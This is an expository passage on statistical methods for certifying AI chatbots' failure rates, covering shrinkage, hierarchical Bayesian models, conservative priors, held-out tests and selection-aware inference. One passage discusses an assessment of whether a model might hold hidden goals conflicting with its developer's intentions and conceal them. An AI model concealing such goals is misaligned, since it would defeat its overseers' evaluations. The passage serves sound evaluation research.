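Unlike the confidence bounds in the previous sections, a posterior bound gives the probability that this candidate's failure rate is below 1.87%, assuming the prior is right. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistical package for AI evaluation, acknowledges that this is closer to what people mistakenly take confidence intervals to mean. The package still uses confidence intervals and leaves a Bayesian version for later.

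### Estimating the prior from the pool

Since the verdict depends on the prior's weight, the developer needs a defensible way to choose it. One approach, empirical Bayes, estimates it from the candidates' own scores. The variance of the observed rates should be about τ² + σ², and the developer can calculate σ² from the length of the test. The steps are:

1. Average the 20 observed rates to get *m*, which is 2% here.
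2. Calculate the variance of the 20 rates.
3. Subtract the error variance, *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*. The remainder estimates τ². If it is negative, set it to zero.
4. Convert τ² into a number of tests with *n*<sub>0</sub> = *m*(1 − *m*)/τ² − 1.

With 500 requests each, luck alone would give the failure counts a standard deviation of 3.1. The standard deviation would be 3.8 under the prior worth 1,000 tests and 5.8 under the prior worth 200 tests.

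If the observed standard deviation is 3.1 or less, the estimate of τ is zero and the discount removes all the differences between candidates. Every candidate gets an estimate of 2%, so the developer might as well choose at random. The relevant evidence is then the whole pool's 200 failures in 10,000 requests, which gives an upper bound of about 2.2% on the shared failure rate, so the developer cannot certify.

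Twenty candidates give only a rough estimate of how much the true failure rates vary. If all 20 were identical, the standard deviation of their failure counts would fall between roughly 2.1 and 4.1 in 95% of pools, so an observed value of 3.8 can't distinguish slightly different candidates from identical ones. The winner's result is some evidence about which prior fits better. The best of 20 would have fewer than 4 failures about 89% of the time if the true rates varied as much as the 200-test prior implies, but only about 40% of the time under the 1,000-test prior. This suggests that the 200-test prior, which lets the developer certify, fits the pool less well.

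The best-known rule for setting the weight from the data comes from Willard James and Charles Stein, who published it in 1961. With a target *m* fixed in advance and *k* candidates, their weight on the observed scores is

$$\hat w=1-\frac{(k-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i-m)^2}$$

Shrinkage moves each score a fraction of the way toward a target. The fraction is small when the scores are widely scattered, so they barely move. It grows as the scores cluster around the target, leaving less weight on each observed score. If the formula gives a negative weight, statisticians in practice replace it with zero.

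James and Stein's method doesn't assume a prior. With at least three candidates and normal errors, its estimates have a smaller total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. According to Gu's *Empirical Bayes Methods*, when every true value equals the target, the average squared error with *k* candidates is at most 2/*k* of the raw scores' error, or a tenth with 20 candidates. But this guarantee covers the total error across all candidates, so it is less useful to a developer releasing a single system. The method reduces the total by biasing individual estimates, and it can pull the estimate for a truly outstanding candidate too far toward the average.

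Both methods so far pull every score toward the center by the same proportion. Tweedie's formula is more flexible. If *f*(*x*) is the density of observed scores across the pool and errors are normal, then

$$E[\theta\mid x]=x+\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log f(x)$$

The winner has an unusually low failure rate, and slightly higher rates are more common, so the slope is positive and the formula raises the estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve with variance τ² + σ², the slope is −(*x* − *m*)/(τ² + σ²), and the formula reduces to the weighted average above.

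Tweedie's formula does not include the prior, so an analyst needs only the distribution of observed scores. Herbert Robbins reported the formula in 1956, and Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined it as a correction for the winner's curse in large sets of estimates. Geneticists have the same problem when they scan the genome for variants linked to a disease and report the strongest effects. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how they sort the scores into bins of equal width and estimate the density from the counts. A pool of 20 candidates is much too small for this method because the slope at the winner's score would depend on one or two results.

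### Why a correct posterior needs no further correction

The previous section showed that choosing the best of several unbiased scores produces a biased winner. One might expect the same to happen when a developer chooses the best of several posterior means. If the prior is right, it doesn't. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let *D* stand for all the test results, let θ̂<sub>i</sub> = *E*[θ<sub>i</sub> | *D*] be the posterior mean for candidate *i*, and let *s* be the candidate that the developer selects after seeing *D*. Then

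$$E[\theta_s-\hat\theta_s]=E_D\big[E[\theta_s\mid D]-\hat\theta_s\big]=E_D[0]=0$$

Once the results are in, *s* is a particular candidate, say number 7. Its posterior mean is, by definition, the average of its true rate over all the situations that could have produced these results. So the expected error is zero for every possible *D*, and it stays zero after averaging over them. The same argument also works for the upper bound. Given any *D*, the selected candidate's true rate has a 5% chance of exceeding its bound, so it exceeds it 5% of the time overall.

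Raw scores don't have this property because they are right on average for a given true rate, whereas the developer knows the score and wants to estimate the true rate.

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the posterior. For a given prior, 4 failures in 500 requests lead to the same estimate whether the winner beat 19 rivals or 1,999. This seems to contradict the formula σ*c*<sub>k</sub>, in which a larger pool means more exaggeration. But a larger pool usually has a more extreme winner, and shrinkage takes more away from more extreme scores. In the normal model the average discount for the best of *k* candidates is

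$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\;c_k$$

When the candidates are identical, τ is zero and this becomes σ*c*<sub>k</sub>, the earlier figure of 1.17 points for 20 candidates. It falls to 0.96 points with the spread of the 1,000-test prior and to 0.63 points with the spread of the 200-test prior.

Many statisticians still find it odd that selection should make no difference. Philip Dawid discussed the puzzle in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994). He saw nothing illogical in the Bayesian answer, but he thought the standard priors behind it assume an unreasonable amount of knowledge.

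In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, Senn (2008) illustrates the answer with a simulation of drug compounds. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew ten true effects from a bell curve with variance 1 and added errors with variance 4 to get the observed scores. The correct weight on a score was therefore 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. He picked one compound at random in half the runs and the one with the best score in the other half. For each group of picks, he then fitted a line predicting the true effect from the score. The slope was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher scores, but a given score predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

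In a later essay, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) explains that knowing the prior, the whole distribution of true effects, is like having already measured thousands of compounds almost perfectly. The nine other compounds in the experiment therefore add practically nothing.

The other scores matter if the developer doesn't know the average in advance. Senn's 2008 paper adds a level to the prior by placing compounds in a class whose average is uncertain. In one example, the winner scores 3 and the others average 1. A prior with a known average gives the winner an estimate of 2, whatever the others scored. With the added level and 100 compounds from one class, the estimate is close to 1 if compounds in a class hardly differ, and slightly above 2 if most of the variation lies within the class. The AI developer is in a similar position because it learned its 2% average from the pool.

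The proof also requires the posterior to include all the relevant results. Senn gives the example of taking 200 measurements of one treatment, splitting them at random into ten groups of 20 and reporting the best group. A Bayesian has to correct for that selection because the other nine groups measure the same treatment. Likewise, an AI developer that runs one candidate with ten random seeds and keeps the best run should combine all ten runs before calculating a posterior. The prior also has to be right. Dawid, commenting on the essay, warned that selection can make the answer far more sensitive to errors in the prior.

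### When shrinkage changes the choice

Shrinkage leaves the candidates' order unchanged when they all take tests of the same length, but it can reverse the order when the lengths differ. Suppose the developer adds a late candidate, has time to test it on only 50 requests, and finds that it refuses them all. Its observed failure rate is 0%, against 0.8% for the earlier winner. Under the 200-test prior, its posterior mean is 4 failures in 250, or 1.6%, so it ranks below the earlier winner at 1.14%. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3.1%. It would need more than 150 requests without a failure to take the lead.

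The reversal improves decisions on average, again if the prior is right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that a candidate's expected true performance, given all the results, is its posterior mean. Picking the candidate with the best posterior mean therefore does at least as well on average as any other way of choosing from the same results.

### Pooling across tests and models

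In real evaluations, questions belong to benchmarks, benchmarks belong to domains such as coding or reasoning, and developers often test several models on all of them. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each level its own average and spread, and shrinks each estimate toward the average of the level above.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, built a software package called HiBayES for this purpose (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). When it compares two models, HiBayES shrinks each benchmark's estimate toward the average for its domain, each domain's estimate toward the model's overall average, and each model's estimate toward the average of all models. A low score on one reasoning benchmark therefore lowers the estimate for the other reasoning benchmark.

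HiBayES also puts a prior on the spread at each level and averages over its plausible values, so uncertainty about the amount of shrinkage widens the final interval. The simple empirical Bayes method above picks one value for the spread, τ, and treats it as certain. The HiBayES approach would suit the invented developer, whose pool is too small to estimate τ precisely.

In the first of Luettgau and colleagues' three examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains. Most of the gap between these two overall figures comes from giving the domains equal weight, which an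 analyst could do without a Bayesian model.

The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. The shrunk estimates were close to the raw ones, as expected with so much data. HiBayES found differences on the same two benchmarks as ordinary significance tests.

The third uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with four models and about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, fitted these results much better than one without that variation. In this analysis, more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

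None of these examples involves picking a winner and retesting it on fresh cases, so they are better evidence that the method is workable than that it corrects the winner's curse. The prior can also shrink differences too much when samples are small. In the first example, the prior for the spread between domains put about 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the model's scale, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The two domains, coding and reasoning, were about 1.8 apart. Eight thousand answers easily outweighed the prior, but with 20 answers per domain, the kind of small sample for which Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method, it would pull the two domains much too close together. In response to the general worry that priors are subjective, they argue that an explicit assumption is at least open to criticism, and they advise simulating data from the prior beforehand to see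 whether the results look sensible.

A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares the hierarchical model with ordinary confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On the agent tasks, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of results. This stability is useful when each attempt is expensive, but some of it comes from the prior, which stabilizes an estimate whether or not the estimate is accurate.

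NIST reached a more modest conclusion about generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related and also estimate variation at several levels. When such a model suits the data, it gives much the same accuracy estimates as simpler methods but needs less data to measure the uncertainty in those estimates. It requires more assumptions than the simpler methods, though analysts can check some of them against the results.

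## When does shrinkage toward past performance mislead?

Shrinkage pulls scores toward the expected value from both sides, so it is not always a cautious correction. It raised the estimated failure rate of the lucky winner, but if past systems were better than the new one, it makes the new one look safer than its own test does.

Suppose the invented developer has a chatbot in service that failed 10 of 1,000 tests, or 1%, and uses this record as the prior for its successor. The successor then fails 25 of 500 requests, or 5%. The posterior mean is 35 failures in 1,500, or 2.3%, so the earlier record masks most of the rise from 1% to 5%. The posterior's 95% upper bound is 3.0%, which is below the 95% lower bound of 3.5% that the successor's results would give alone.

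The developer still couldn't certify a system with 25 failures, but could certify one that had deteriorated less. With this prior, a successor can fail up to 11 of the 500 requests, an observed rate of 2.2%, and still keep its upper bound below the required 2%. A successor whose true failure rate is 3% would pass about 18% of the time. Without the prior, the limit is 4 failures.

The calculation goes wrong because it treats the predecessor's 1,000 tests as if the successor had taken them. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that with the wrong prior, the posterior also no longer protects against the winner's curse.

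### When the new system comes from a different population

Engineers have long faced this problem when predicting hardware reliability. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that data on an old system often make a poor prior for a new one, because they don't reflect changes in design, use and environment. Updating this prior with new results by Bayes' rule then makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The paper recommends modelling the changes, and notes that uncertainty about their effect will often outweigh the information in the old data.

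Suppose a successor's true failure rate differs from its predecessor's by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. After the 1,000 tests, the uncertainty about the predecessor's rate has a standard deviation of 0.31 points. Variances add, so the standard deviation for the successor is √(0.31² + 1²), or 1.05 points. A beta prior with a mean of 1% and this spread has the weight of only about 90 tests, so 25 failures in 500 now give an estimate of 4.4% instead of 2.3%.

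It is hard to know how much systems change from one release to the next. A developer can compare its earlier releases, but it may have only a few, and a new training method may cause a larger change than any before.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) addresses this problem for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to a small group of customers in April. It assesses whether the model has dangerous, coherent goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. Anthropic believes that its earlier models could not reliably hide such goals across heavy use, and it saw no warning signs after releasing them. It therefore concludes that its development process tends to produce models without such goals. But capability increased more from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases, so Anthropic now gives this argument less weight.

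Lowering the weight is the right direction, but the update doesn't quantify it, so readers can't tell whether the weight fell slightly or almost to zero. The argument also depends on the older models having been too weak to hide a problem, and that weakness makes their clean record less informative about a more capable model.

### Which past systems count?

Anthropic still sees some value in the argument when it considers the parts of model development that matter most for alignment. Mythos Preview differs from its predecessors in capability, but Anthropic made it in a similar enough way to group it with them. The public update omits some of the reasoning to protect intellectual property, so outsiders can't fully judge the grouping.

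A prior is always based on a reference group, and a candidate belongs to many. The invented developer's 20 candidates average 2%, and with a prior worth 1,000 tests the winner's upper bound is 2.17%. Suppose the winner is one of six candidates with a stricter filter, and those six average 1.2%. If the prior uses the smaller group's average with the same weight, the upper bound falls to 1.54%, and the developer can certify.

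The smaller group is better if the filter really prevents failures. But the developer could also have grouped the candidates by checkpoint, prompt or temperature, and some of these groups will have low averages by luck. Trying several groups and keeping the most favorable one is another choice by score, and it brings the winner's curse back through the prior. To prevent this, the developer can name the group before it sees any results. Otherwise, it can report the bound for every group it could reasonably have used, and certify only if every bound passes.

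### When a few systems are very different

Shrinkage can mislead when the prior has the right average but the wrong shape. A normal prior shrinks the gap between each score and the average by the same proportion. This works badly when the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that most systems are nearly alike and a few are very different.

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studied about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Most changes did almost nothing, but a few had large effects. The distribution that best fit these effects had tails so heavy that its variance was infinite.

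*Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, a later guide by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), calculates how large a measured improvement must be before a change is worth its cost. A company should make the change when the posterior mean exceeds the cost, so at each threshold the posterior mean equals the cost. The table compares these posterior means with the estimates from a normal prior that roughly matches the mean and variance of the Bing data. Under that prior, the weighting formula keeps about 40% of every gap between a measured improvement and the prior mean.

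| Measured improvement | In standard errors | Estimate with heavy tails | Estimate with normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.054% | 2.39 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.61 | 0.050% | 0.031% |

A result of 2.39 standard errors would usually count as statistically significant, but the true effect is likely to be less than a fifth of that size, and the normal prior overstates it by a factor of two. For the largest result, however, the normal prior shrinks the estimate too much.

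The same thing could happen with chatbots. Suppose 95% of the invented developer's candidates have a true failure rate of 2%, while the other 5% have a working safeguard and a true failure rate of 0.5%. A candidate with 7 failures in 500 requests gets an estimate of 1.99%, because it is almost certainly an ordinary candidate that got lucky. The estimate is 1.58% with 4 failures and 0.56% with one. The beta prior worth 1,000 tests gives 1.8%, 1.6% and 1.4% for the same three results. The two priors give similar estimates for the actual winner but very different ones for a candidate with a single failure.

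A developer with enough past data can learn the right discount without choosing a shape. Coey and Cunningham, in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, split each of 226 Facebook experiments at random into two smaller ones and learned to predict the result of one half from the other. If large effects usually reappear in the second half and small ones vanish, the prediction rule will discount large effects less than small ones. Their predictions had 44% lower squared error than the raw estimates and 18% lower than James–Stein shrinkage. But a developer with 20 candidates has few examples to learn from, and probably none as extreme as the candidate it most wants to judge.

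### Are made-up priors worse than none?

Without good data, a developer has to get its prior from judgment. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, Christian Smith's essay on Coverage Critic, objects to this practice. Smith used to work at GiveWell, which recommends charities by estimated cost-effectiveness. He accepts the Bayesian correction for organisations with plenty of data on both their earlier estimates and the results that followed. Most charitable projects have no such data, so people invent a prior.

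Smith calls this a "wrong-way reduction", a term from the writer David Chapman for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something even harder to get. In Smith's example, people are asked for the probability that an all-powerful god exists. One atheist might answer 10%, another 1% and a third 0.001%. These answers all mean "unlikely", but they would lead to very different decisions if used in a formula. Treating the options as equally likely doesn't help, because not knowing the probabilities is different from knowing that they are equal. Smith suggests using several models, testing them where results come quickly, and learning more about the subject.

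Several people had defended the Bayesian approach. Smith and Winkler described it as "disciplined skepticism", and Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, called the solution straightforward. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was more moderate. He thought that people can rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit formula, but that intuition draws on much experience and can serve as a prior. Christian Smith replied that this is ordinary good judgment, and that calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that people have to turn their uncertainty into probabilities anyway to act.

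A developer doesn't need a full prior to make a decision, because it can refuse to certify a system until it has run more tests. But it can't avoid assuming a prior by using the raw score, which amounts to a flat prior and leaves the winner's curse uncorrected. The objection is therefore stronger against precise numbers than against shrinkage itself. It is also stronger for risks with little track record. A developer can compare earlier estimates of harmful responses with later counts, but no one has a long record of how often new models turn out to have dangerous hidden goals.

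### Checking the prior against the results

The developer can check a prior by comparing the test results it predicts with the actual ones. A prior with a mean failure rate of 1% and the weight of 1,000 tests predicts about 5 failures in 500 tests, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The chance of 25 or more failures is less than two in a million. If that many occur, the developer should stop using the old record and find out what changed.

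Smaller conflicts are harder to detect. Ten failures is twice the expected number, but the prior gives a 6% chance of 10 or more, so a check at the usual 5% level would not flag it. The posterior upper bound would be 1.85%, and the developer would certify the system. A successor with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would have 10 failures or fewer 58% of the time. So the check detects a very large increase in the failure rate, which the developer would probably have noticed anyway, but often misses one just large enough to make the system unsafe. *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, a guide from the drug company Novartis's research arm, NIBR, describes conflict between a prior and new data as a continuum, with no clear point at which it begins.

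### Priors that give way

Drug researchers can put fewer patients in a trial's control group if earlier trials show how patients fare without the new drug. But the new trial's patients may differ from the earlier ones. In *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) developed a prior that greatly reduces the weight of the old data when they conflict with the new trial's data.

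They first fit a hierarchical model to the earlier trials, which gives a prediction for the new control group that allows for differences between trials. They then mix this prediction with a vague prior that would fit almost any result. Bayes' rule updates the weights of the two parts as well as the estimate within each. If the old record starts with weight *w*, and the two parts give the observed result probabilities *f*<sub>old</sub> and *f*<sub>vague</sub>, its new weight is

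$$w'=\frac{w\,f_{\text{old}}}{w\,f_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\,f_{\text{vague}}}$$

Suppose the invented developer gives its predecessor's record a weight of 90% and a flat prior the other 10%. The flat prior gives every number of failures from 0 to 500 the same probability, 1 in 501. The record gives exactly 25 failures a probability of about 1 in 1.2 million, so its weight collapses:

| Failures in 500 | Estimate from old record alone | Weight left on old record | Estimate from mixture |
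|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00% | 99.8% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 1.33% | 99% | 1.34% |
| 15 | 1.67% | 87% | 1.86% |
| 20 | 2.00% | 16% | 3.82% |
| 25 | 2.33% | 0.4% | 5.17% |

The mixture fixes the original example but reacts slowly. At 15 failures, three times the expected number, the old record still has 87% of the weight. This is partly because the flat prior spreads its probability over failure rates up to 100%, which nobody expects, and so gives little probability to any realistic result. If the developer replaces it with a beta prior with a mean of 5% and 95% of its probability below 15%, the weight on the old record at 15 failures falls to 39%. Someone still has to choose the vague prior and its starting weight, and both choices affect the verdict in borderline cases.

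### The worst prior that fits the evidence

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) began a line of work that answers Christian Smith's objection more directly. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support and leaves the rest of the prior open. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the assessor finds the one that gives the least favorable posterior and claims no more than that posterior supports.

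Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. The assessor's main belief is that, with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required limit *p*. Suppose the car then has no failures in *n* trials. The worst prior has only two points:

1. The favorable probability, θ, goes to a rate of exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. A lower rate would explain the clean results better.
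2. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above the limit *p*. A higher rate would be easier for the test to rule out.

Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that the system meets the limit:

$$c=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the conservative method requires 69 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it requires 476 million. For the invented developer, with a 2% limit and a goal of 0.5%, the method requires 50 requests without a failure at 90% prior confidence and 339 at 10%, compared with 149 when the developer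 uses no prior.

The method requires much more evidence once the system has failed. The worst prior can then put the favorable probability on an almost perfect system, and even one failure makes such a system unlikely. Zhao and colleagues therefore set a floor, the lowest failure rate that is technically possible. In their example with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, while a flat prior requires 6.4 billion. The invented developer's winner has 4 failures in 500. With 90% confidence in the 0.5% goal and a floor of 0.1%, the method gives less than 44% confidence that the winner meets the 2% limit. The prior behind this figure is hard to believe, since it allows only failure rates of 0.1% and 2%. Finding evidence for further beliefs would rule out such extreme priors.

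Zhao and colleagues also consider a new version that replaces an old one. The assessor must then also believe, with probability φ, that the new version is no worse than the old. If φ is at most 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence is zero, however many tests the old version passed.

Even with stronger prior beliefs, a longer failure-free record for the old system can reduce confidence in the new one. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the old chatbot fails at most 0.1% of requests and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, and allows that the old one might never fail. The new one passes 150 tests without a failure. If the old one passed 500, the formula gives 98.9% confidence that the new one meets the 2% limit. If the old one passed 5,000, the confidence drops to 49%. In the worst case, the entire 10% chance that the new chatbot is worse falls on the possibility that the old one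 was perfect. A longer clean record makes it more plausible that the old one was perfect, and therefore that the update made it worse.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also relaxes the assumption that test results are independent, which matters for AI tests built from templates. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure, rather than a bound on its failure rate.

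Someone still has to justify θ in conservative Bayesian inference, and expert assessments can be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had both undergone thorough safety assessments. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), the same researchers propose introducing a new type of system gradually. Operators first limit its use to keep the total risk acceptable while confidence is low, then expand its use as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

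## What does a held-out test establish?

A fresh test of the chosen candidate doesn't need a prior, unlike the Bayesian corrections, which depend on one that someone has to defend. The hypothetical developer freezes the chosen candidate, tests it on 500 new harmful requests from the same population and counts 10 failures. The observed failure rate is now 2.0%, up from 0.8%, and the exact upper bound is 3.37%, so the developer cannot certify the system.

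### Why the fresh result is free of the winner's curse

The winner's first score was too good on average because luck in that test helped decide which candidate won. Luck in the new test can't affect the choice, because the choice has already been made. If candidate 7 won, its chance of failing a new request is its true failure rate, whatever happened in the first test, just as if the developer had chosen it at random.

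To put this formally, let *s* be the chosen candidate. Let *K*<sub>i</sub> be the number of failures that candidate *i* would have on the fresh requests, and *U*(*K*<sub>i</sub>) the 95% upper bound calculated from them. The chance that the bound is too low is

$$P\big(p_s>U(K_s)\big)=\sum_i P(s=i)\,P\big(p_i>U(K_i)\mid s=i\big)=\sum_i P(s=i)\,P\big(p_i>U(K_i)\big)\le 0.05$$

The second equality drops the condition that candidate *i* won. This is valid because the choice depends only on the old requests and *K*<sub>i</sub> depends only on the new ones. The same step would be wrong in the selection test, because learning that candidate 7 won makes it more likely that its failure count was low.

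The result doesn't depend on the number of candidates or how the developer chose among them. If all 20 candidates truly fail 2% of requests, a fresh test with the same limit of 4 failures cuts the chance of a false certification from 43% to 2.8%.

The argument holds only if the developer freezes the whole candidate, including its prompt and filter threshold, before the test. The developer also has to fix the pass rule in advance, or it could look at the 10 failures and decide that six were unfair. The new requests have to be independent of the old ones. If both sets come from the same few templates, a candidate that did well on those templates by luck will do well on them again.

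A fresh result is unbiased but still noisy. A candidate with a true failure rate of 0.8% would fail 10 or more of 500 requests in only 0.8% of such tests, so the winner's first score was almost certainly too good. But a candidate with a true rate of 1.5%, which meets the requirement, would fail that many in 22% of them. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the developer's system is safe enough.

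### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer can't use the requests in a held-out test to choose a candidate. For the invented developer, setting them aside makes the selection scores only slightly less precise, because a selection test needs responses from all 20 candidates and a held-out test needs them from only one. If the developer can collect 10,000 responses in total, it could use 500 per candidate for selection. Using 475 instead leaves 500 for a held-out test and raises the standard error of each selection score from 0.63 to 0.64 percentage points.

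The right size for the held-out test depends on the pool. Suppose one of the 20 candidates has a true failure rate of 0.5% and the other 19 have a rate of 2%. The table shows the developer's chances of finding the safer candidate and certifying it, with a total of 10,000 responses and ties broken at random.

| Held-out requests | Selection requests per candidate | Chance of choosing the safer candidate | Failures allowed in held-out test | Chance that it passes | Chance of choosing and certifying it |
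|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 490 | 84% | 0 | 37% | 31% |
| 500 | 475 | 83% | 4 | 89% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 81% | 12 | 99.8% | 81% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 77% | 29 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 56% | 83 | over 99.9% | 56% |

A held-out test of 200 requests allows no failures, so even the safer candidate usually fails it. A test of 5,000 requests is much larger than necessary and leaves too few requests for finding the right candidate. The best split in this example gives about a tenth of the budget to the held-out test. The chance of a false certification is about 2% or less in every row.

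The best way to divide requests between selection and the held-out test depends on the candidates. If they are nearly equal in quality, choosing well gains little, and the developer should use more requests for the held-out test. If one is much better than the rest, a short selection test is enough to identify it. The developer can also save money by dropping weak candidates early and using the remaining selection requests on the strong ones. Doing so would complicate a correction based on the selection scores, but the held-out test is valid however the developer chose the system.

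Holding out test cases has a greater downside when they are scarce. Suppose experts have written 500 difficult scenarios, and every candidate can easily be run on all of them. Holding out half leaves 250 for choosing and 250 for the final test. With 250 cases, the final test allows only one failure, so a candidate with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass just 64% of the time.

### Algorithms that can return nothing

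In *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) made this division of the data part of the design of learning algorithms. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon.

The user of a Seldonian algorithm defines a function *g* that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and a tolerated chance of error δ. If *a*(*D*) is the solution that the algorithm returns when it receives the data *D*, the requirement is

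$$P\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

For the invented developer, *g* is the failure rate minus 2%, and δ is 5%. The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to search for a solution that performs well and looks likely to pass the safety test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on *g* for that one solution, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the solution if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

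In step 2, the algorithm uses the amount of data in the safety test to predict the upper bound the test will compute for each solution. It can then avoid a solution that performs very well but would probably fail. The winner's curse affects these predictions too, so it helps to make them pessimistic. A poor prediction can lead the algorithm to choose a solution that fails the safety test, but the test is still valid.

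With 10 failures in 500 fresh requests, the algorithm would return no solution. The definition counts this as safe, so an algorithm that never returned a solution would satisfy the requirement. The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe solution, but it doesn't ensure that 95% of the returned solutions are safe. If all 20 candidates have true failure rates slightly above 2%, the algorithm still returns one of them almost 2.8% of the time, and every solution it returns is unsafe.

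An ordinary learning algorithm always returns its best attempt, so someone has to notice when it isn't good enough. Allowing the algorithm to refuse to return a result removes that burden. However, a developer with a release date may be tempted to repair the system and rerun the same 500 requests, which would no longer be fresh.

### One system or the whole tuning procedure?

Developers often leave part of the search to software. A tuning program writes many prompts, scores them on a set of development questions and returns the best one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the score of that particular prompt from the average score of the procedure that found it. With other development questions, or another random seed, the same program might have returned a different prompt. The procedure's score is an average over all these possibilities:

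$$\theta(B)=E\big[\mu(W^{\text{new}},\hat a(B;D))\big]$$

In this formula, *D* is the set of development questions, *B* is the tuning budget, *â* is the prompt that the program returns, and μ is the expected score of that prompt on a new question *W*<sup>new</sup>.

The average failure rate across a tuning program's runs is useful to a company that is choosing between two programs or expects to retune its product every month, but it is the wrong quantity for a safety certificate. Suppose half the runs produce a chatbot that fails on 0.5% of harmful requests, and the other half produce one that fails on 3%. The average is 1.75%, below a 2% limit, but half of the chatbots are well above the limit. A held-out test of one frozen candidate estimates the failure rate of the chatbot that users will get.

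Measuring the procedure directly means rerunning it many times and testing every result. Zhang and colleagues propose a cheaper method called SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN), which starts after a single search has ended:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the tuner kept.
2. Take a pool of questions that the tuner never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
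3. Score every prompt on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights.
4. Score every prompt on the held-out half, and average these scores with the weights from step 3.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The weights make this a "soft" selection. Instead of taking only the top prompt, SIREN gives a prompt with score *s*<sub>k</sub> the weight

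$$q_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{l}e^{s_l/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how strongly the weights favor the best. The result is the expected score of a rule that picks one prompt at random with these probabilities.

Soft selection makes the confidence intervals more reliable. When two prompts are almost equally good, changing a few questions can switch the winner, and a standard calculation misses this uncertainty because it treats the winner as fixed. In simulations of such near-ties, 95% confidence intervals covered the target as little as 89.8% of the time when the method always took the top prompt, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with soft selection.

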